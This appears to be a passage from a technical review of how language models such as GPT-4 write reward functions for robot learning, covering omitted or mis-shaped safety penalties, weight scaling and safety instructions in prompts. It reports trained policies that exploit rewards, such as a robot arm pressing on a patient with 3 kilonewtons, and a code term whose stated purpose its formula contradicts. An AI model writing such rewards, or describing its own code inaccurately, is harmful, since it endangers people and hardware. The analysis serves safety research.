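Xie and colleagues used their method on hardware despite the missing penalties. They trained policies in simulation to move and stack cubes, then ran them on a real arm after minor calibration and with random noise added. On the real arm, the policy output small changes in gripper position, and separate software calculated the joint angles. The demonstration covered task completion, so it does not show how hard the gripper pressed or how close the joints came to their limits.

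### How often the published code lacks a penalty

The next table counts the reward functions that compute each kind of penalty. It includes functions that compute a penalty but never use it, as in the human-written reward for pushing blocks. Effort penalties include those on the size of the robot's commands. For Eureka, the table uses the last version of each appendix example and leaves out the run with human comments.

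| Reward functions | Number | Effort | Action rate | Joint limit | Contact or collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: Go1 without safety wording | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: Eureka examples | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: Text2Reward manipulation, basic prompt | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: Text2Reward manipulation, with worked example | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4: Text2Reward back flip and leg wave | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
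| People: Go1 and a robot hand, for real hardware | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People: Eureka's two-handed tasks | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People: Text2Reward manipulation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of GPT-4's 22 reward functions penalizes joint limits. Twelve penalize effort, but 11 of those come from prompts that suggested it. The prompts for the eight functions in the first two rows name no penalties, and only the humanoid's function penalizes effort.

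The human-written code also has large gaps. Both rewards for real hardware penalize torque, and the one for the robot hand, which rotates a cube, also penalizes mechanical work. Of the nine human-written rewards for simulated benchmark tasks, only two compute an effort penalty. One never uses it, and the other gives it a weight of 0.000001. Whether the author expects to run the policy on a real robot may therefore matter as much as whether a person or a language model writes the code. The simulated humanoid is an exception, because its designers had defined costs for energy and joint limits.

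These counts are not estimates of how often GPT-4 omits a penalty, because the published functions are search winners and examples chosen to make a point. None of the three papers reports an omission rate. Xie and colleagues generated 10 reward functions for each of 10 tasks with each of two kinds of prompt and checked all 200 by hand for programming errors. They classed 87% of the functions from the basic prompt and 90% of those from the prompt with a worked example as correct. A function with no safety terms would count as correct if it ran without an error. Checking the same 200 functions for safety terms could have yielded an omission rate.

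### What a reliable count would need

A count of missing safety penalties should start with a list of the penalties each task requires, written before anyone reads the code. Human-written rewards can't serve as that list alone. GPT-4's basic reward for lifting a cube includes every safety penalty in the expert code and adds one, while its reward for the Go1 lacks seven of the nine in the human-written version. A better list would be based on the hardware and surroundings, such as the torque the motors can sustain and the objects within the robot's reach.

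The list also needs rules for unclear cases. Ma and colleagues say that GPT-4's Go1 reward has "just a generic action smoothing term for safety", which means they don't count its angular velocity penalty. Another reader might count it, because a steadier torso makes a fall less likely. It would help to record separately whether the code computes a penalty, whether it adds the penalty to the total and what weight it uses. The list should also show whether the necessary variable was available, because a model that ignores a contact-force reading has made a different mistake from one that never had the reading.

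The sample should include every candidate, because counting only the winners can give a misleading omission rate. If half of the candidates penalize joint limits, and a candidate without the penalty is three times as likely to win, then 75% of the winners will omit the penalty, compared with 50% of all candidates.

A count of safety terms should include reward functions that crash. In the check by Xie and colleagues, 3% of the functions from the basic prompt used an attribute that doesn't exist. A model might write a penalty on contact force using a variable it invented. The code would fail and the search would discard it, so a count of only the working functions would miss the penalty.

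A model can write different code each time, so estimating how often it omits a torque penalty takes repeated samples. If a single function lacks the penalty, the exact 95% confidence interval for the omission rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If all 16 functions in a batch lack it, the interval runs from about 79% to 100%. These intervals assume independent samples. That holds for the first batch in Eureka, but the functions in each later batch all revise the same earlier function and tend to share its gaps.

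The test should also cover several models, because GPT-4, released in 2023, wrote all the model-generated code in the table. Current models might include more or different penalties. Ma and colleagues repeated some Eureka experiments with the older GPT-3.5, and Xie and colleagues tried two open models, Llama 2 and Code Llama. Both groups compared the models' task performance but did not report which safety terms each model wrote.

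A comparison between engineers and models should give both the same environment code, task sentence, and time to revise their work. A second version of the prompt could add only that the policy will run on a real Go1, without asking for safety. If the model then penalizes high torque and joint-limit violations, it omitted those penalties under the first prompt mostly because it lacked context. If it still omits them, it has failed to infer from the hardware that the reward needs them.

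## Safety penalties with the wrong shape or weight

A reward function can penalize every hazard and still train a robot to ignore them all. A penalty works only if it grows as the motion becomes more dangerous and is large enough, compared with the task reward, that the robot gets more total reward by avoiding the dangerous motion.

### When breaking a limit pays

Suppose a robot can earn extra task reward G by exceeding a limit, and the penalty term measures the violation as V. If the term has weight w, exceeding the limit changes the total reward by

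G − wV

The violation therefore increases the total reward whenever w is less than G/V, the break-even weight. This threshold depends on the task terms as well as the penalty. If someone doubles the weight on speed, G doubles, and an unchanged penalty that used to deter the robot may no longer do so.

The invented humanoid from earlier had a violent gait that reached 6.0 meters per second with 40 knee impacts a minute, and a gentle one that reached 5.6 meters per second with two impacts a minute. Suppose the reward is speed minus w times the impacts per minute, and the robot can also stand still, which earns zero.

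| Weight w | Violent gait | Gentle gait | Standing still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (too small) | 5.96 | 5.60 | 0 | Violent gait |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 0 | Gentle gait |
| 3 (too large) | −114 | −0.40 | 0 | Standing still |

The gentle gait scores highest for any weight between about 0.011 and 2.8. The range is this wide because the robot has only three options. A real robot can violate a limit by any amount, so the shape of the penalty matters too. If each unit of violation adds g to the task reward, a linear penalty wV removes the violation completely once w exceeds g. A squared penalty wV² never removes it completely, because the penalty grows very slowly near zero. The best policy violates the limit by g/(2w), so doubling the weight only halves the violation.

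Some task terms are so large that any ordinary penalty is negligible. In Eureka's FrankaCabinet reward, an open drawer adds about 2,440 at every time step. Eureka's prompt suggests normalizing reward terms to a fixed range. If GPT-4 had added a joint-limit penalty that ranged from 0 to 1, opening the drawer one step sooner would have offset roughly 2,400 steps at the maximum penalty, ignoring discounting.

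### An angular velocity penalty that shrinks with speed

To illustrate how GPT-4 improves a reward, Ma and colleagues print the code for a task in which a robot hand turns an object. It includes a term named `angular_velocity_penalty`. Let ω be the object's angular speed. The penalty is

exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The code multiplies this by 0.2 and subtracts it from the reward. The exponent becomes more negative as the object speeds up, so the penalty falls. The table compares the published penalty with two corrected versions. All the values come from evaluating the formulas, not from a trained robot.

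| Angular speed ω | Published: 0.2 · exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) | Corrected, with a ceiling: 0.2 · (1 − exp(−5(ω − 0.5))) | Corrected, linear: 0.2 · (ω − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 0.079 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.184 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.50 |

The published version of the penalty discourages only a narrow band of speeds just above the threshold, so a hand that turns the object at 0.6 can avoid nearly all of the penalty by speeding up to 1.5. If the simulator reports radians per second, as is usual, that band corresponds to about one turn every 10 seconds, and a hand that reorients objects briskly will spend little time in it.

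The likely cause is reusing a form that works well for task terms. To reward closeness to a target, GPT-4 often writes exp(−k · error), which is 1 when the error is zero and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The same code uses this form for the object's orientation. With a minus sign in front, it gives the largest penalty to the smallest excess. Eureka's prompt may encourage this, since it recommends exponentials for normalizing terms. But GPT-4 can get the shape right. Its revised reward for pouring from a kettle penalized the distance between the fingers and the handles with 1 − exp(−0.1 · distance), which increases with distance.

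Neither correction is ideal. The penalty with a ceiling is almost the same at a speed of 1.5 as at 3.0, so a hand that already spins the object fast gains little reward by slowing down. The linear penalty keeps rising with speed, but at 4.5 it reaches 0.8, which cancels the maximum combined reward from the two task terms. A designer has to decide which speeds are dangerous before choosing between the two penalties.

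The rotation penalty that GPT-4 added to the hand's reward between two rounds of search has the same fault. Its threshold is 5, the factor in the exponent is 10 and the weight is 1. When the object spins just above 5, the penalty is nearly 1, about three times the average orientation reward in the previous round. At 5.5 it is 0.007. GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the rise in the hand's score gave no reason to recheck it.

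Reward reflection would probably not have exposed the mistake either, because this penalty averages close to zero both when the object stays below 5 and when it spins at 8. Someone reading the summary would likely assume that the object was turning slowly. Feeding the function a series of rising speeds and checking that the penalty never shrinks would expose the mistake without any training.

A larger weight would not help either. In the first example, speeding up from 0.6 to 1.5 reduces the penalty by 0.12. Multiplying the weight by 10 increases that reduction to 1.2.

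Task terms can have the same kind of fault, and the trained robot can still score well. In another published reward for a robot hand, the term for keeping the fingertips near the object gives a higher value to a fingertip 0.5 away (1, the maximum) than to one 0.09 away (0.41). A separate penalty for having any fingertip out of range partly compensates. The hand trained with this reward still scored 45% higher on Eureka's normalized score than one trained with the human-written reward. A high task score is therefore poor evidence that every term in the code does what its name suggests.

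### Penalties that measure the wrong thing

In the humanoid reward that GPT-4 revised in response to a person's comments, the joint-limit penalty is incomplete. The code counts the joints whose scaled position is above 0.99. The scale runs from −1 at a joint's lower limit to 1 at its upper limit, so a knee jammed against its lower stop incurs no penalty. The range of array entries that the code checks also leaves out one of the 21 joints.

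From the second version on, the code includes a jumping penalty meant to apply when both feet leave the ground. The penalty reads entries 54 and 55 of the observation array. In the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this humanoid, those entries hold the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings come later. If the run used the same order, the penalty applies when a joint force is exactly zero, which is little evidence that the feet have left the ground.

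The fifth version also discards its safety penalties when the torso is below 1 meter or the body is rotating fast. It first subtracts the penalties for energy use and joint limits, but in those situations it then replaces the whole reward with −1. A robot in a low crouch therefore earns −1 whether it moves gently or slams its joints into their stops. Subtracting 1 from the running total would have kept the other penalties.

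### What the humanoid pays for effort

In the automatic search, GPT-4 gave the running humanoid a penalty on effort that does point the right way. Let v be forward speed and E the size of the action, meaning the square root of the sum of the 21 squared motor commands. Leaving out the small term for torso height, the reward is

exp(v/5) − exp(E/5)

The strength of this penalty depends on how large the commands can get. If each command lies between −1 and 1, a common convention in simulated robotics, E cannot exceed √21, or about 4.6, and the penalty ranges from 1 with the motors idle to 2.5 with every motor at full command. Without such a cap, the penalty could be severe, reaching about 55 at an E of 20.

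An extra exp((E − v)/5) meters per second of speed offsets each extra unit of E. This amount falls as the robot speeds up, because the speed bonus grows more and more steeply while the effort penalty has a ceiling. The next table shows how much extra speed offsets the 0.92 added to the penalty when every command rises from half to full.

| Current speed (m/s) | Extra speed that pays for going from half to full effort (m/s) |
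|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 |

The middle row shows roughly the speed the humanoid had reached in the previous round, judging by its speed bonus. At that speed, the penalty is large enough that a runner that could gain only 1 meter per second by doubling all its commands would earn more reward by not doubling them. But the penalty is weakest at high speed, where a fall or an impact would do the most damage.

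It also does little to protect any single joint, because E pools all the motors. If 20 motors stay at half command and one knee goes from half to full, the penalty rises by only 0.05. A robot running at 5.3 meters per second offsets that by running 0.09 meters per second faster. A limit on each motor's command, or a penalty on the largest one, would protect the knee better.

### Correct terms at incompatible scales

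The break-even calculation assumes that training finds the best policy, but badly scaled weights can also prevent this. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, using a point that moves around a plane and should reach the center. Its reward is minus the distance to the center, plus a constant bonus b for touching an object that is always attached to it. They trained policies with 10 random seeds for each value of b. The policies learned well with b = 1 and did much worse with b = 10.

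In an episode of fixed length, a constant bonus at every step cannot change which policy is best. In this experiment, though, it made the reward differences between good and bad positions small compared with the total, and so harder to learn from. An oversized bonus could presumably make a safety penalty harder to learn from in the same way, although the experiment had no such penalty and measured only success.

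The ARCHIE system gives robots a very large reward for finishing a task. GPT-4 writes the reward terms and a test for success, and a fixed formula sets the success reward at 10 times the maximum episode length, multiplied by the sum of the current bonuses or by 1, whichever is larger. With a maximum episode length of 1,000 steps, success is worth at least 10,000. This kept robots from loitering to collect small bonuses, and GPT-4's rewards trained policies more consistently with the formula than without it.

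The formula also strongly rewards speed. Training discounted future reward by 1% per step, so when success is near, finishing one step (a hundredth of a second) later reduces the total discounted reward by about 100. A penalty smaller than that will not make the robot take even one extra step to be gentler. Yet the prompt advises that "penalties for unwanted actions should be very small in absolute value" compared with positive rewards.

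In ARCHIE's task of lifting a blue cube without disturbing a red one, GPT-4 followed this advice. The penalty for moving the red cube 1 centimeter is 0.01, while the reward is 3 for each finger that touches the blue cube and about 60,000 for success. A separate rule protects the red cube by ending the episode, and with it the chance of the success reward, once the cube has moved more than 5 millimeters. In another task, sliding a stack of two cubes, GPT-4 received the same prompt but did not follow the advice. It set a penalty of 1,000 for letting the cubes separate, which is 100,000 times the penalty for moving the red cube 1 centimeter.

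For both tasks, the user's description gave failure conditions with exact distances, and GPT-4 turned them into code. It was less reliable with requirements that had no number. The description for the stack asked the robot to avoid touching the upper cube, and one for lifting a vial asked it to avoid touching the vial's carrier. Neither reward has a term for this contact, although the system supplies a function for detecting it.

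Turcato and colleagues evaluated ARCHIE by success rate on 10 manipulation tasks and demonstrated some of them on a real two-armed robot. They did not tune or compare any weights for safety.

### Searching for better weights

Language models are not especially good at tuning the numbers in reward code. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran Eureka with the model DeepSeek-V3 and found that performance got worse during the search in 23% of Isaac Gym tasks. There are only nine such tasks, so the figure presumably counts repeated runs. In three-quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the numbers, not the reward terms. On at least one task, it kept switching among a few sets of values without improving.

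Their own system has the language model propose the reward terms and uses Bayesian optimization to set their weights. It succeeded 68% of the time on average across 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 47% for Eureka. When they had the language model set the weights instead and kept the rest of the system the same, the results got worse.

This system might give an unusual safety term a better chance than Eureka does. It measures how often similar terms recur across the model's samples and tunes the rare ones more. A joint-limit penalty that appeared in one of 16 samples would get an uncertainty score of about 0.94, high enough to count as potentially novel. But the tuning maximizes only the task score, so in the humanoid example it would choose a weight below 0.011, which is too small to stop the violent gait. More effective tuning would choose such a weight more reliably.

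Mo reports that Bayesian optimization reached its result 35% faster than a language model tuning the same kind of numbers on the Isaac Gym tasks. The effect on a safety term depends on what the optimizer maximizes, which the paper describes in two ways. In one passage, each term has its own objective, such as performance on smoothness, which could produce a smoothness penalty strong enough to work. In the worked example, the objective is each term's contribution to task performance, so a penalty that slows the robot would lose weight. The paper reports task scores and success rates, but no separate measure of smoothness or safety. Tuning terms one at a time has another drawback, because a penalty's break-even weight changes whenever the task's weight does.

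Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Text2Reward, made safety an explicit goal in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*. Their simulated vehicles collect data from sensors and must avoid collisions, stay inside a border, reach sensors in time and save energy. The language model writes one reward term for each requirement. After each training run, it reads a text summary showing which requirements are still unmet and adjusts the weights, repeating this until the trained vehicles meet all of them.

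*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested its weight search by starting with a weight on energy use that was 500 times too large. GPT-4o needed an average of 5.2 rounds to recover, over five runs, and the smaller GPT-4o mini needed 8.6, with five sets of weights tried in each round. GPT-4o first changed the weight fivefold at a time, then took larger steps, then smaller ones as the vehicles began to collect data on schedule. A baseline modeled on Eureka took small steps and often raised other weights at random when it should have cut the energy penalty.

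An oversized energy penalty is relatively easy to find because the vehicles visibly fail at their task. But a collision penalty 500 times too small would leave the task score unchanged or even raise it. This search could still detect the problem because it requires zero collisions.

Xie, Xu and colleagues also reversed the sign of the collision penalty by hand, so that the vehicles earned reward for colliding. When a Eureka-style prompt gave the model the whole function and its training results, the model adjusted only the weights, even after being told that the code contained errors. It found the reversed sign when a separate prompt had it examine the collision term alone, compare it with the requirement and list possible reasons for the failure. They tested this with one deliberate error, which was cruder than the error in GPT-4's angular velocity penalty, where the sign in front is correct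 but the sign in the exponent is wrong.

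## What safety instructions in the prompt achieve

The most direct remedy for a missing safety penalty is a safety instruction, a few sentences added to the prompt that ask for safe, smooth or hardware-friendly motion. The main evidence that this helps is a comparison in DrEureka, on one robot and one task. The robot walked when GPT-4 had received the instruction and fell at the starting line when GPT-4 hadn't. But the instruction named nearly every safety term that GPT-4 then wrote, so the comparison is good evidence that the model follows specific requests but weak evidence that it can find constraints nobody stated.

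### How DrEureka works

In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues wanted policies that learn entirely in simulation and then run on a real robot without further training. They considered adding safety terms by hand to a finished reward function and decided against it. Someone would have to define the terms, and a term with too large a scale could make the robot overly cautious. They put the request in the prompt instead, expecting GPT-4 to balance safety against the task while writing both. The method then runs as follows:

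1. GPT-4 receives the task, the safety instruction and the environment code, and Eureka's search produces a reward function and a first policy.
2. The system changes one physical property of the simulation at a time, such as friction or added mass, and records the range over which the first policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these ranges and writes 16 plans for domain randomization, each specifying which properties to vary and by how much.
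4. The system trains policies under each plan, and people test them on the real robot.

Because the search still ranks candidates by task score, the instruction influences which reward functions GPT-4 writes, but not which of them wins.

### The comparison on the Go1

To isolate the effect of the instruction, Ma and colleagues compared two policies that had both trained without domain randomization.

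| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

When the prompt left out the safety instruction, the resulting reward function taught the simulated robot to run with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. This gait worked in the simulator, but the real Go1 immediately fell on its face. The policy trained with the reward function written with the safety instruction covered an average of 4.17 meters of a 5-meter track.

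The difference is large, but it comes from one winning reward function per prompt. Ma and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds, so the ± figures reflect variation in training and in the robot trials, but not in GPT-4's code. A second search without the instruction might have found a reward function that produces a usable gait, and a second search with it might have failed.

The outcome also measures walking rather than safety itself. Falling face-first is bad for the hardware, but Ma and colleagues did not report motor torque, joint-limit violations or impact forces for this comparison. The robot that reached 1.21 meters per second could therefore have been straining its motors without this appearing in the results.

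With the same human-designed domain randomization, the reward function GPT-4 wrote with safety instructions in its prompt produced a speed of 1.35 meters per second on the robot, and the human-written one produced 1.32. GPT-4's function had far fewer penalties and did about as well on speed. The comparison isn't exact, because the human-written function was used with a curriculum of different speeds.

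### What the instruction contained

The longer prompt added three kinds of information to the one-sentence task:

- The policy would train in simulation and then run in the real world.
- It should be as "steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate."
- The torso should stay near a height of 0.34 meters and level with the ground, and the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits.

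GPT-4's final reward function was a product:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5g) · L · exp(−0.1‖Δa‖)

Here, v is forward speed, h is torso height in meters, g measures how far the torso is from level, and Δa is the change between consecutive commands. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

Every factor after the first corresponds to a phrase in the instruction, and GPT-4 copied the height of 0.34 from it. The function has no factor for torque, collisions, joint acceleration or vertical speed, which the human-written reward penalizes but the instruction doesn't mention. It also lacks the penalty on body rotation that GPT-4 wrote without being asked in the other condition. Perhaps a detailed list leads the model to treat it as complete, but two reward functions are too few to tell.

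The longer prompt added all three kinds of information together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but the formulas hint that the safety instruction mattered. If the robot runs with its torso 10 centimeters too low and tilted by 10 degrees, the height factor is 0.61 and the orientation factor is 0.42, so the robot loses about three-quarters of its reward. A robot that drags its hip is likely to have both faults, and the reward function written without the safety instruction deducts nothing for either.

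Smoother commands are a less likely explanation. When the command changes by 1 unit, the instructed reward loses about 10%, while the other reward function subtracts a quarter of the maximum speed reward. GPT-4 therefore penalized small jumps in the command less when asked for minimal action rate. The posture targets, which a person supplied, probably explain most of the effect.

### A joint-limit factor that cancels the whole reward

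GPT-4's reward multiplies its terms, which makes the joint-limit factor unusually strict. If one joint goes past its limit, the robot gets no reward at that step, however fast it is running. Under the human-written version, a joint that is 0.01 radians (about half a degree) over its limit reduces the reward by only a tenth of the maximum speed reward.

A product of this kind also can't fall below zero, so the robot never benefits from ending a run early, as it can when large penalties are subtracted.

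The factor is still not a hard constraint, because a violation removes only the reward for that step. A gait that passes a limit on 1 step in 20 loses 5% of its reward, but its total reward is still higher if the violations raise the reward on the other steps by more than about 5.3%, ignoring discounting. Once one joint is past its limit, the reward for that step is already zero, so it doesn't fall further if a second joint exceeds its limit or the torso tilts. The factor also doesn't penalize a leg that pushes hard against a limit without passing it. A torque penalty would discourage that, but the function has none.

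### Requests and code in three tasks

Ma and colleagues used safety instructions for two more tasks. In one, the LEAP robot hand rotates a cube in its palm. In the other, the Go1 balances and walks on a yoga ball. The table compares the instructions with GPT-4's final code. In the formulas, q is the set of finger joint angles and q₀ is the set of their starting values.

| Task | Request in the prompt | Term in the final reward function |
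|---|---|---|
| Running | Torso near 0.34 meters | exp(−5 · height error) |
| Running | Torso level | exp(−5 · orientation error) |
| Running | Smooth legs, minimal action rate | exp(−0.1 · change in command) |
| Running | Avoid joint limits | Reward of 0 if any joint is past its limit |
| Cube | Near-zero linear velocity of the cube | −3 · speed |
| Cube | Cube stays in the hand | −5 if it falls |
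| Cube | Fingers near their starting position | −0.2 · ‖q − q₀‖ |
| Cube | Smooth and steady policy | No term for commands or torque |
| Cube | About 0.25 radians per second for safety, though faster is acceptable | Reward that keeps rising above 0.25 |
| Ball | Penalize jittery or fast actions | −1 · average change in command |
| Ball | Penalize unsafe or infeasible actions | Possibly −0.3 · average size of command |
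| Ball | If using torque, a weight near 0.00001 | None |

GPT-4 wrote a matching reward term for every request that named a measurable quantity and a direction, except the optional request about torque. It did worse on vaguer requests, and none of the three reward functions has a safety term that clearly goes beyond the prompt.

#### Rotating a cube

The cube prompt included a request for a smooth and steady policy. GPT-4's code penalizes movement of the cube through space, which steadies the cube, but it doesn't penalize jumps in the motor commands. It also lacks the human-written reward's penalties on torque and work, and none of its inputs measures either quantity.

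The code also sets `angular_velocity_penalty_coefficient` to −2.5 but never uses it. Counting safety terms by searching for the word "penalty" would wrongly include this variable.

The speed request had a mixed result. For a rotation speed ω above 0.25 radians per second, the code gives a reward of 0.25 + (1 − exp(0.25 − ω)). A cube turning at 1 radian per second earns 0.78, about three times the reward at 0.25. Ma and colleagues write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster than 0.25, but the published code provides one. GPT-4 also capped this term at 2.5, which has no effect because the formula never exceeds 1.25. The 0.25 figure was not a firm limit for the hardware. The prompt allowed faster rotation, and Ma and colleagues chose 0.25 because the simulator measured high rotation speeds inaccurately.

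On the real hand, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, while the human-designed policy turned it 3.24 radians. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. Ma and colleagues didn't test a reward written without the safety instruction on this task, so the instruction's effect here is unknown.

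#### Walking on a ball

The ball prompt has the broadest safety wording of the three. Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to "prioritize safety, robustness, and feasibility over performance" and to penalize unsafe, infeasible, jittery, or fast actions.

GPT-4 raised the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 after the first round of feedback, and the weight is 1.0 in the final function. That function also penalizes large commands. The broad request or the words "fast actions" may have prompted this penalty. GPT-4 wrote no term for joint limits or for hard contact between the feet and the ball, though a careful engineer might include both under "unsafe."

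The published training logs suggest that the larger weight had an effect. Dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the length of the run gives the average change in command at each step. This average was about 1.1 at the start of training in both rounds. By the last recorded checkpoint, it had risen to 3.0 with a weight of 0.1, but only to 1.8 with a weight of 0.5. The second policy was thus about 40% less jerky, and it also stayed on the ball much longer. GPT-4 changed the height term in the same revision, so the larger weight may not explain all of the improvement.

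The fitness function gave the search no basis for rejecting this penalty, because it counts time on the ball and a robot that jerks its legs is likely to fall off.

Specific instructions can also mislead, as the suggested torque weight shows. If each of the Go1's 12 joints exerts 20 newton-meters and the code sums the squared torques, a weight of 0.00001 gives a penalty of 0.048 per step, while the two task terms can add up to about 3.5. If GPT-4 had included the term at that weight, the torque penalty would have barely affected the robot. The prompt also included advice to keep such weights small, which GPT-4 did not follow when it set the final smoothness weight. That weight would subtract about 1.8 per step from the reward of a policy as jerky as the second one.

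In the lab, the Go1 stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds while a person held a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe area. Outdoors, it lasted more than four minutes, with additional controls that limited its speed. As with the cube, there was no comparison without the safety instruction.

### When the word "safe" was not enough

Part of DrEureka comes closer to a test of general safety wording. When GPT-4 wrote the domain randomization plans for the running task, every version of the prompt gave the goal of running at 2.0 meters per second "while remaining steady and safe in the real world." The versions differed in what they told GPT-4 about the physics. All the policies trained on the same reward function, which was written with the safety instruction.

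| Information about physical properties | Average speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Ranges in which the first policy still succeeded | 1.66 |
| Names of the properties only | 0.09 |
| Names and very wide default ranges | 0.08 |

In each of the last two rows, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, even though the reward function had four safety terms and the prompt included the word "safe". Many immediately triggered the cutoff that protects the motors. Information from the simulator about which conditions the robot could handle did help.

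This experiment concerns the simulated physics, not the reward code, so general wording might do more when GPT-4 writes a reward. But it is strong evidence that safety terms in the code don't guarantee safe motion, because a reward function that produces a reasonable gait under one set of physical conditions can produce a violent one under another.

The missing torque penalty may have mattered here too, since no term in the reward discouraged the robot from over-exerting itself. Ma and colleagues also trained policies on the full ranges from the second step, without having GPT-4 narrow them. On the real robot, these policies used more hip torque than those trained with GPT-4's narrower ranges. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the wide friction range, which forced the robot to over-exert itself.

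### Later systems and newer models

Later papers cite the Go1 comparison more often than they test it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, repeats the result but describes no replication. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) credits DrEureka with showing that safety-aware prompting makes rewards harder to exploit. The Go1 comparison used only one reward function per prompt, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

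The best opportunity for a replication so far was a large benchmark by Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They implemented 14 reward-writing methods, including DrEureka with its safety instruction, but their main comparison covers six other methods, and they did not include safety wording among the 30 design choices they switched on and off. The closest choice was adding general tips on reward engineering to the prompt, which had no clear effect on task scores.

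Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than GPT-4, wrote all the rewards in that comparison. One policy, which had a simulated robot arm scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. It is unclear from the force alone whether the reward function lacked a force penalty or had one that was too weak, but the result suggests that a newer model won't reliably solve the problem without further help.

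A newer model can also fail to deliver what the user explicitly requested. Lee and colleagues ran a Eureka-style search with GPT-5 and instructed it to make a humanoid walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The trained humanoid kicked or threw the package. Li and colleagues report that a model that rated videos of the robots gave this search 0.47 out of 1 for following instructions across four humanoid tasks. Lee and colleagues' own system scored 0.70. Both systems followed instructions closely on 12 shorter tabletop tasks.

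Maintaining contact resembles a safety requirement because both concern how the robot does the task. A thrown package still reaches its target, and the Eureka-style search received only numerical feedback. A safety instruction could fail in the same way if the search doesn't measure whether the robot obeyed it.

Recent reward code may include more penalties. In Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra's *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's reward function for a simulated Go1 penalizes torque, sudden commands, body rotation, tilting and falling. Neither of DrEureka's running rewards penalizes torque. But the 2026 task is to stay near one spot and recover from pushes, so calm motion is part of success. The difference may therefore have little to do with the model. The 2026 reward function has no term for joint limits or contact force either.

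Another approach is to take numerical values from recordings of expert motion. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose formal rules for how a four-legged robot should move, without choosing the values. The recordings are used to set the values and to filter out rules that the experts systematically violate. This could remove the need for a person to specify values in the prompt, such as the torso height of 0.34 in DrEureka's. So far, the evaluations are all in simulation and don't test safety wording.

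The nearest direct comparison of general and specific safety wording comes from video generation, not reward code. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), which tests models that generate videos of robots carrying out instructions, compared four prompts on the video model Kling-v2.6, using 20 instructions to damage the surroundings or attack people. One prompt had no safety wording, one allowed a safe alternative, one asked the model to refuse and show no action, and one named the specific harm, such as "do not damage the environment." The safety wordings reduced unsafe videos, but failure rates of 40–60% remained. These rates don't carry over to reward functions, because a model that writes code for a well-meaning user faces a different problem, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will obey a stated prohibition.

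### What remains untested

A useful experiment would add one kind of information to the prompt at a time:

| Prompt | Added wording | What the change would test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task only | Baseline |
| 2 | The policy will run on a real robot | Whether context is enough |
| 3 | Keep the motion safe and easy on the hardware | Whether a general request helps |
| 4 | A list of hazards, such as high torque and hard impacts | Whether the model needs the hazards named |
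| 5 | Numerical limits for each hazard | Whether the model needs the numbers |

DrEureka's running comparison skipped from the first prompt to something between the fourth and fifth. The prompts in between matter most in practice, because a user who doesn't think of joint limits can still write "keep it safe."

The first part of this experiment, checking whether the code contains a torque penalty, requires no training and no robot. About 80 reward functions per prompt would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share that include the penalty.

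Testing the effect on robots would take more work, because it would require several independent searches per prompt, more than one kind of robot, and measurements of torque, joint-limit violations and impacts alongside speed. Deliberately leaving one important hazard off the list in the fourth prompt would also be useful. If the list covers joint limits and impacts but not torque, and the model still writes a torque penalty, it has supplied a constraint that the user left out.

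## Simulation studies that measure unsafe motion separately from success

Researchers can find a missing penalty by reading the reward code, but they have to train a policy to see whether the robot moves dangerously without it. Two Stanford students tested this in a small course project dated 2025. They had GPT-4o write rewards for two simulated tasks with the Fetch robot arm, trained policies on those rewards, and counted violent commands separately from successes.

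### The Fetch arm tasks

In the first task, the arm picks up an object and carries it to a target. In the second, it pushes an object so that it slides to the target. Let d be the object's distance from the target in meters and a the action. GPT-4o's first attempts, which the students call single-shot rewards, were:

- Pick and place: 1 if d is below 0.05, and −d otherwise
- Sliding: −d − 0.01‖a‖

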